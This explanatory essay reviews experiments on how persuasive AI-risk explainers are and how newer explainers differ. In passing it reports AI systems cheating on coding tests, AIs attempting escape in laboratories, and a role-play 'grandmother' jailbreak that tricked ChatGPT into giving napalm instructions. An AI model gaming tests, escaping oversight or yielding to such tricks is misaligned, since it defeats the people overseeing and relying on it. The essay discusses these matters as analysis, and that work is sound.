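*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) reports an experiment that assigned each participant an essay by the last digit of their birth date. People with a 0 or 1 read Urban, 2 or 3 a draft of Alexander's FAQ, 4 or 5 Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, and 6 or 7 Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The rest read the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a computer simulation. Carroll's essay isn't about AI risk, so his readers served as a control group. Final digits are close to random, so the five groups should have been similar before they read anything.

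The title Alexander gives for Urban's essay is that of its first part, which is mainly about how fast machines might improve. If his participants read only that part, they did not read about Turry, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether Urban's case that a superintelligence would be dangerous persuades readers.

Alexander removed the authors' names and hosted all five pieces on his own site. About 67 per cent of readers had no idea who wrote theirs, 23 per cent had a vague guess and 10 per cent were fairly sure. He had told them to stop if they got bored, but 70 per cent said they finished the piece and another 22 per cent said they read at least half.

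Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Alexander had chosen the main one in advance: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" About half also answered before reading. He did not give the others this pre-test because he worried that people would remember their first answer and adjust the second to please him. Both groups changed in the same ways.

Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. The four AI essays differed significantly from the control but not from one another. After a month about two-thirds of the effect remained. Alexander said in a comment that concern had risen by 0.5 and then fallen by 0.2. The initial rise was 5 to 6 per cent of the scale's length. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, ordinary members of the public shifted a stranger's view of a policy by about as much in a fourteen-minute text conversation.

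Participants also rated five separate claims.

| Claim | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| It will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| It will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |

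All the changes were statistically significant except the change of zero. Alexander treated the claims as steps in an argument and found that the two weakest were that human-level AI will arrive this century and that takeoff will be fast. He found this rather encouraging, because the argument for taking the risk seriously does not strictly depend on either.

The scores aren't probabilities, though, so multiplying them doesn't show how likely the whole chain of claims is. One commenter pointed out that a 1, labelled "very unlikely" on the form, might mean 14 per cent to one person and 0.01 per cent to another. Another found four people who gave the highest score to human-level AI this century, to its hostility and to its victory, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. These answers can be consistent, because the question about hostility included the assumption that nobody made any particular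 effort to prevent it. Someone who expects researchers to make that effort can accept every claim without being very worried.

### How much of the rise came from the arguments?

The experiment's purpose was obvious, and a commenter on the results suggested that some readers had just been polite to a blogger they liked. The commenter doubted that someone "less beloved" would get the same result. Alexander replied that several control readers had been puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI, so not all of them had recognised it as a control. He added that he had given half the participants no pre-test partly because of this worry, since they would then have no earlier number to raise. The commenter answered that this missed the point, because people may be more willing to agree with a claim while someone is trying to persuade them of it, whether or not they have already given an answer.

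At least one participant admitted to something similar, having felt obliged to show some increase so as not to look "unacceptably unswayed by argument". Alexander hoped to ask again after a year, when he expected people to have forgotten which essay they had read, but two participants told him they would remember.

The control group only partly solves this problem. Some of its members guessed their role and repeated their earlier answers, so they were under less pressure to change them than the people reading about AI. One control reader thought Carroll had made her slightly more doubtful that people could simulate a human-level mind. If others reacted the same way, part of the gap between the groups came from Carroll lowering the control group's scores. A participant suggested adding a group that would answer the questions twice and read nothing, which would have shown how much answers change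 on their own.

Even if the essays caused the rise, their arguments may not have. The essays emphasise different points, yet Alexander found little sign that any of them worked better on any particular claim. He wondered whether people who become more worried in general raise all their answers. A commenter thought it more likely that reading anything long about AI risk brings the subject to mind. Nobody in the experiment read an essay arguing that the danger is overblown, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Belief in a takeoff within a year, which both Urban and Alexander work hard to support, rose by twice as much as belief in human-level AI this century, which is a small hint that the arguments mattered.

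Dropout affects the result after a month more than the immediate one. Alexander wrote of three thousand participants, but a commenter who looked at the data counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and 2,347 to the second, a loss of 35 per cent. The commenter asked whether people who disliked the whole idea had stayed away the second time. Alexander didn't dispute the figures, but replied that the rise had occurred on the first day, before anyone could drop out. This is a good defence of the 0.5 rise, but not of the finding that two-thirds of it lasted, since the people who returned may have been the ones who had stayed interested. Alexander's *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016) also at first lacked an option for birth dates ending in 8, which belonged to the control group, though he fixed that quickly.

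Other figures from the comments need more caution. A participant calculated that 62 to 64 per cent of the people who read each AI essay had been persuaded, compared with 50 per cent of the control group. If so many people had gone up by a point or more, and only about one in twenty had gone down, the average rise should have been somewhat above 0.5. The spreadsheet may have treated a missing first answer as zero, which would count almost everyone who skipped the pre-test as persuaded. In that case, probably between a quarter and a third of the essay readers became more worried, and far fewer of the control group did.

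### Which essay to send a friend

Alexander ended by advising people to send their friends Urban's essay, though he warned that he might be overinterpreting noise. His reasons were that his own essay had produced few of the largest jumps, Cantor's readers had lost more of their concern over the month, and some people had found Cohen's essay repulsive. His data don't support a ranking. Cantor pointed out that his essay had done nearly as well as the others at about a fifth of the length, which matters when choosing one for a busy friend.

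Commenters' tastes varied widely. Several liked the FAQ best and planned to send it to sceptical friends. One objected to Urban's graph of human progress, which has no units, and said she would normally have given up after two paragraphs. Another stopped reading Cantor when he told her what she was thinking and got it wrong. All the core essays risk losing readers this way, because they answer doubts they assume the reader has.

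Some readers didn't share an assumption the essays made. One participant found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if all it wanted was paper clips, and said the essay had done little to address this. Alexander's ten-point scale can record that such a reader's view didn't change, but the comments are more useful to a writer who wants to know why.

### Newcomers and experts

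The essays were meant for people who had never thought about the subject, but only about 2 per cent of the participants in Alexander's experiment had never heard of the debate. Another 60 per cent knew it fairly well. The remaining 38 per cent had "a little familiarity", and their concern rose by 0.8.

Alexander concluded that these people had moved no more than better-informed readers, because their rise of 0.8 wasn't very different from the overall average of 0.5, given the smaller sample. But that average includes them. If 38 per cent of participants rose by 0.8 and everyone together rose by 0.5, the others rose by only about 0.3. The difference may still be noise, but if anything the figures suggest that the essays worked better on the people they were written for.

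A study of a public talk found the same pattern more clearly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

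| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups began with similar estimates, so the talk itself seems to have made their estimates diverge. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models are easier to align because they learn from human data. But only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to support a theory.

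The study had weaknesses that Alexander's didn't. It had no control group, people gave their second answers the same evening, and one of its two authors gave the talk being rated. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at 40 to 60 per cent or higher. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put it at 5 per cent. Part of that gap comes from the wording, because the Harvard question included the assumption that nobody outside the companies would do much to stop them.

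A less enthusiastic audience responded differently. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four polls of about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the risk, read one of eleven short texts, including a control, and estimated it again. In the first poll, many more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The organisers called this a "small and scrappy poll" and hadn't checked it carefully. A reader commented that adding counterarguments had reversed the direction of the effect, and proposed following each counterargument with a reply. Alexander's FAQ does this throughout, so it would be a good way to test the proposal.

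### What AI researchers wanted to read

Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading conferences, to rate introductory texts (*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns, 2022). The texts did not include any of the core essays. The researchers scored each text from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

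The researchers' favourite was a series of posts called *More Is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. A talk by Gates and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. The researchers tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, though Gates and Burns thought these were great and they were popular with effective altruists. The researchers wanted evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear. So they would probably have preferred Piper's recorded cases to Urban's discussion of nanobots.

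But a text can be popular because readers can accept it without changing much. Several commenters on Gates and Burns's survey pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment in his posts and makes no explicit claim about extinction. One guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on exactly as before. Gates and Burns didn't ask participants whether they had changed their minds. They also included Gates's own talk in the survey. Participants knew who was running it and had not yet been paid, although Gates said they seemed happy to criticise the talk.

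Some commenters were uneasy about the exercise itself. One was "extremely worried" about choosing arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. Six years earlier, a reader of Alexander's results had made the related point that a modest success in persuading people does modest harm if AI risk isn't worth bothering about. Neither study can show whether the arguments are true, because a false argument could have produced the same scores.

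### From reader to researcher

None of the studies above measured what people did afterwards. Alexander measured opinions, but the movement he belonged to needed researchers and money. A commenter suggested letting participants donate at the end of a future experiment, which would have shown whether a half-point increase in concern was enough to make people act.

A decade of essays for general readers had not reached many AI professionals. Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts with strong technical skills had encountered few of the field's basic ideas.

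Evidence that the essays brought people into the field is mostly anecdotal. One participant in the 2016 experiment said Urban had been their introduction to AI risk, and that the weak graphs hadn't hidden the main points. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* set out to collect such histories more systematically. Its organisers expected about 100 people already engaged with AI safety to say where they first met the subject and which arguments now convinced them. In the comments on the *Analysis*, the organisers of a series of research events offered to share a 70-person survey on "what converted you", but only privately.

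Even a full set of answers would cover only the people who stayed. If half of them named Urban, we would know that his essay was a common way in, but not whether it brought in one reader in a hundred or one in a million. We also wouldn't know how many would have arrived anyway through Bostrom's book or a friend.

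## How were the essays revised, and what do newer explainers do differently?

The core essays have changed little since they first appeared, although many new readers have now used a chatbot and bring different doubts. Newer explainers try to answer those doubts, but they differ in which danger they present first.

### Small changes to the core essays

In a note at the top of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, an editor calls it "several years out of date" but recommends it as a solid introduction for laymen. A second note, after the answer on whether it is too early to worry, gives GPT-4's exam results and adds that the model can write poetry and play chess. Neither note is dated, but both must be later than GPT-4's release in March 2023.

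The other 22 answers have no notes, though several need them more than the answers that have them. In answer 4.1, Alexander says that computers follow instructions "with no common sense". Chatbots now often understand badly worded questions, which casts doubt on that claim. Answer 6 still gives the number of organisations working full time on the problem as three, and mentions companies only as "getting involved".

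Nobody has corrected the smaller slips either. Alexander defines a petaflop as a trillion operations a second, and commenters pointed out that it is a quadrillion. His comparison still holds because he measures both computers in the same unit. Another commenter reported a sentence that breaks off in the middle of the word "idiot", and it still does. The FAQ now records what a well-informed writer thought in 2016, with a warning at the top. Keeping the dated examples under a warning is more honest than quietly replacing them, but newcomers have to work out for themselves which arguments depend on them.

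The revision to Piper's article changed its central claim. She originally wrote that prominent academics and many AI researchers believe advanced AI, if deployed carelessly, "could end all life on earth". A repost by TheWAY, dated 27 December 2018, has this wording, so the change probably came after the article's first week. In the later version, AI "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". In the same introduction, a "catastrophic threat" became a "catastrophic danger".

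The new wording is easier to defend. Nothing in Piper's argument suggests that a machine would kill fish and bacteria as well as people, and in her own scenario it kills people to get their computers. The revision also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. This brings it closer to what researchers mean by an existential risk, which matters because the sentence reports what other people believe. But the new version is vaguer, and a reader might reasonably ask what counts as a good future and who decides.

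Urban added Drexler's remark about gray goo to his essay but left in the forecasts that Muehlhauser had questioned, such as advanced nanotechnology by the 2020s.

### The FAQ that nobody replaced

In the comments on the *Superintelligence FAQ*, the reader who had once called it a "go-to" said it still was, but wished for a more recent one. A sceptic called the lack of one a "red flag" and suggested that people may struggle to write a good case for AI risk because the case is weak.

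The replies were mostly practical. The FAQ's admirer liked Alexander's prose, felt awkward about copying it with changes, and thought writing something new took a lot of skill. They also mentioned Stampy, a question-and-answer site now called AISafety.info, but the sceptic found it even shallower than the FAQ. Someone else guessed that everybody was too busy keeping up with the news. These reasons are believable, since an explainer can go out of date whether or not its argument is sound.

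The sceptic's next point, which was harder to answer, was that another retelling of Bostrom's book has little value for people who know the arguments and don't accept them. A better FAQ would address their particular objections. The sceptic preferred the series *AGI safety from first principles*, which makes an argument that the FAQ barely considers. According to the series, a machine doesn't automatically start to plan and act on its own account as it gets cleverer, because training has to develop those abilities.

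One commenter defended the old warnings, saying they assumed a machine that learns only from rewards. An AI trained that way to cure cancer, without first learning language, might well choose the missiles, the commenter argued. On this reading, Alexander described the dangers of a method that developers didn't rely on at first. They have since added a good deal of reward training to their language models, and the cheating in coding tests suggests that this training brought some of the old problems with it.

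Another commenter described how MIRI's audience had changed. In the 2000s, its introductory materials mostly argued that smarter-than-human AI was possible and important. In the 2010s, its website focused on technical papers and workshops. MIRI then announced a shift to "broad public communication", and its largest such effort is a book.

### MIRI's answers for people who have used a chatbot

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's communications team assembled an online Q&A to go with it, and colleagues who work on governance helped with a draft treaty. None of the core essays had proposed a treaty or a law.

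In Alexander's FAQ, each doubt leads to the next, whereas MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* advises against reading the website's material from end to end. The book contains the whole core argument, and the website is for people with a particular objection, who can submit a question if they don't find theirs. This meets the sceptic's complaint, because the list can grow as objections change. But the core essays presented their whole argument for free, while a newcomer who reads only the free part of MIRI's case gets many answers without the argument that connects them.

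Only the book now covers some of the oldest questions. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* refers readers to the book on whether machines can become smarter than people and whether intelligence has a practical limit. Alexander spent much of his FAQ on such questions.

The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 2* responds to the view that AI is "just another machine" or "just another tool". That view is the successor to the old objection that computers only do what people tell them. Alexander answered that programmers would leave something out of their instructions. MIRI now answers that developers don't write a model's behaviour. They use gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the model, each in the direction that improves its output. The resulting model runs on a computer, but nobody designed its parts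 as an engineer designs an engine. The core essays had said little about this.

MIRI's *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* answers a newer objection (a token is a word or part of one). MIRI replies that a picture of a red flower can still show a flower even though a computer stores it as ones and zeros. It then gives the example of an online interview in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The transcript contains the answer but none of the thinking, so a system that has to predict the answer must make up for the missing thinking in some way. MIRI concludes that prediction requires an understanding of the world.

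This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that prediction must be shallow. It applies best to perfect prediction, though, and a real model can often do fairly well by imitating similar answers. It also concerns only a model's abilities. A system could predict a professor flawlessly without having goals, so anyone who doubts that a text predictor can have them needs a further argument. The best available is that companies now train these predictors to complete long tasks as agents.

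Much of the older case survives. The Spectator's summary of the book mentions machines with utterly foreign goals, people as a source of useful atoms, and an explosion of self-improvement, all of which Urban's readers would recognise. Einstein also reappears, in a "civilization of immortal Einsteins". The summary compares transistors, which can switch a billion times a second, with human synapses, which fire at most a hundred times a second, and says that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. The two speeds differ by a factor of ten million, which would give more than 800,000 years a month, while a thousand years implies a factor of only 12,000. Neither number means much without knowing how many times a transistor must switch to do the work of one synapse.

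The book also has an imagined AI like Turry, called Sable, but there are also real events to cite. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI trying to escape in a laboratory can seem "kind of cute" at present and isn't close to succeeding. He expects the same strange drives to be fatal in much smarter systems. His examples are better than Piper's game glitches of 2018, because an escape attempt at least resembles the behaviour that the theory predicts. He still has to show that the drives will persist as models improve, which the laboratory incidents can't establish.

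### Carlini's case without the apocalypse

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning models, wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. The essay, about 10,000 words long, is addressed to himself five years earlier, when he wasn't worried. In 2019 he had gone to a dinner that OpenAI held about its new language model, GPT-2, intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He was right about GPT-2, which did no damage, but he now thinks this was only because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone, and that the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

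Carlini argues that a criminal who wants to write a convincing email that seems to come from the victim's boss has to research the victim for hours or days, which is profitable only if the victim is rich. Most people are also reluctant to rob pensioners. A language model can do the research cheaply and without that reluctance. Developers already train models to write answers that people prefer, and Carlini asks why criminals wouldn't use the same method to train models to write emails that people fall for.

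Surveillance has a similar history. In 1900, it took a team of trained people to follow a dissident. By the 1950s one person could listen to several telephone lines, and by the 2000s one person at a desk could track almost anyone. Each step reduced the number of people who might refuse the work or tell a newspaper about it, and Carlini fears that AI could reduce that number to nearly zero.

He gives seven numbered threats and one extra that he calls 3.5. The core essays had little to say about most of them.

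| Carlini's threat | What the core essays had on it |
|---|---|
| Phishing and other cyberattacks at scale | Machines that hack for their own purposes, not for criminals |
| Mass surveillance | Almost nothing |
| Models in jobs beyond their abilities | Piper's biased predictions of reoffending |
| Outsiders tricking those models (3.5) | Almost nothing |
| Job losses | A clause in Urban, an aside in Piper |
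| Concentration of wealth | Urban's remarks on sharing the gains |
| Concentration of power | Alexander's obedient superintelligence at Google |
| An ordinary person doing great harm | Urban's terrorists, who need a superintelligence |

Hardly any of the threats in Carlini's essay require a machine with aims of its own. The main danger in Alexander's FAQ is a machine that disregards what its makers meant, but the machines Carlini describes usually do what their owners want, so making models more obedient would make some of his threats worse. Teaching models to refuse bad requests would help, but he gives two reasons to doubt that it will be enough. People can trick a model into breaking its rules, as they once did by asking ChatGPT to play a grandmother who told bedtime stories about making napalm. Models also can't check what users tell them. Somebody who asks for the weakness in a program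 "so I can patch it" may want to attack it, but a model that refused every such request would be useless to honest programmers.

Carlini relies on real cases, whereas the core essays relied on imagined ones. Landlords use models to screen tenants, and rejected applicants can't find out why they were rejected. Google reported a father to the police after its software flagged a photograph he had taken of his child for a doctor. Waymo's driverless taxis went from 10,000 trips a week in November 2023 to 150,000 a year later, and no driver earns anything from those trips. One example, a bank whose model approves fraudulent loans, is invented, and Carlini says so. He also forecasts at least a 10 per cent chance that American unemployment will exceed 10 per cent within five years if nobody intervenes. People can check whether that happens, but a single outcome can't show whether 10 per cent was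 the right number.

Carlini says that extinction, which he calls Doom, is "strictly less likely" than his other threats and would come after them. If a machine can't reach the point of killing everyone without these lesser harms happening first, extinction can't be more likely than they are. He admits that the argument fails in a fast takeoff, which he thinks unlikely, because nobody would have time to react. He also admits that people might see all the lesser harms happen and get used to them.

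Carlini thinks that policies against the early harms can later be extended to address the risk of extinction. This may be true of some, such as testing models before release, but a right of appeal for rejected tenants does nothing about a model that deceives its makers. He is more persuasive when he argues for starting with job loss, because people dismiss the whole subject when they hear about solar panels covering the farmland.

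He hopes that even sceptics will agree that if models become highly capable, people should take precautions. He compares this to agreeing that if anybody proves the Earth is flat, he will sue the officials who faked a round one. The joke shows the weakness of the proposal, since he can agree without giving anything up or committing to anything. Piper had looked for similar common ground when she quoted Yann LeCun.

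Carlini also describes people who think AI is "just a grift", like the trade in digital collectibles. This suspicion has partly replaced the older complaint that AI risk is science fiction, and it makes warnings from AI companies sound like advertising. Carlini can answer it better than Yudkowsky can, because he can point to phishing, which needs models little better than those of 2025. But he was about to start work at Anthropic, as he rightly mentions, so he is not an ideal source on whether AI companies exaggerate.

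### Piper and Alexander return to the subject

Piper's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In 2018 she tried to overcome her readers' disbelief, and now she expresses disbelief at what the companies are doing. Several chief executives have said they intend to build a superintelligence that surpasses people in every way, which she calls "ludicrously dangerous". She thinks they mostly escape accountability because the plan sounds too ludicrous for people to treat as a danger. She also dismisses several side topics, including the changing politics of the AI world, as not worth her readers' time when the question is human extinction.

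This is more forceful than her Vox article and depends less on theory, since anyone can look up what the executives said. It also relies on the executives' word. A reader who suspects they talk about superintelligence to impress investors would want a reason to believe they can build it.

One reader of The Argument, who builds AI agents, objected that in their experience it is hard to get an agent to do anything complicated without "very, very specific instructions", and that making one work at all takes real engineering. Few critics of the 2016 essays could have had such experience. But it is evidence about current tools, and METR's time horizons suggest that those tools are improving quickly.

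Alexander has also returned to the subject, in a reply to an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, overlaps a good deal with Alexander's by its writer's own account. It adds biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and uses the history of chess much as Alexander's FAQ used the history of Go.

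*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The claim that there are "speed limits" to progress continues the older argument about takeoff, and the claim that people can control AI without aligning it continues the one about locks and off switches. The claim that advanced AI will spread slowly even after it is built is largely new. An insurance company, for example, may take years to trust a new system with insurance claims. The core essays passed over this issue because their machines, such as Turry, act for themselves and don't need customers to adopt them.

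### Would a rival country go ahead anyway?

Piper had already raised this worry in 2018. Now that MIRI has helped to draft a treaty, its supporters need an answer.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, attempted one in a comment on his review of the book. If China's leader believed that AI posed such a threat, the reader argued, it would be in his own interest to agree to mutual disarmament, just as the Soviets agreed to New START and withdrew their missiles from Cuba. (New START was actually signed with Russia, in 2010.) The argument is sound, but it depends on China's leader believing this, and American leaders would have to believe it too. Each side would also need to check on the other. That would be easier than in Urban's story, since no small start-up could now afford to train a leading model.

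### How likely do they think catastrophe is?

The newer explainers disagree about how likely disaster is. MIRI's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would add that to the warning. The literal claim is that people will die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes, which is still a much stronger claim than Carlini would accept. *So where's this AI thing going*, another explainer for laymen with its own list of questions, calls the future "undecided" and says there is time to build AI more carefully.

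Some of the new explainers tell readers about this disagreement. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video about the book. The video's companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists critiques by Joe Carlsmith and the philosopher Will MacAskill. It also lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett and two colleagues. Cegłowski had made the same complaint of unfalsifiability about superintelligence in 2016.

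A single writer's view can also change quickly. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, the blogger behind Noahpinion argued that language models would not destroy the human race. About three years later he argued that a superintelligence would probably coexist with people, and within a couple of months he wrote that AI would inevitably disempower them. When readers asked what had changed his mind, he answered in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the simple answer was that he was in a worse mood because his rabbit was ill, though he also said that things had become scarier since 2023.
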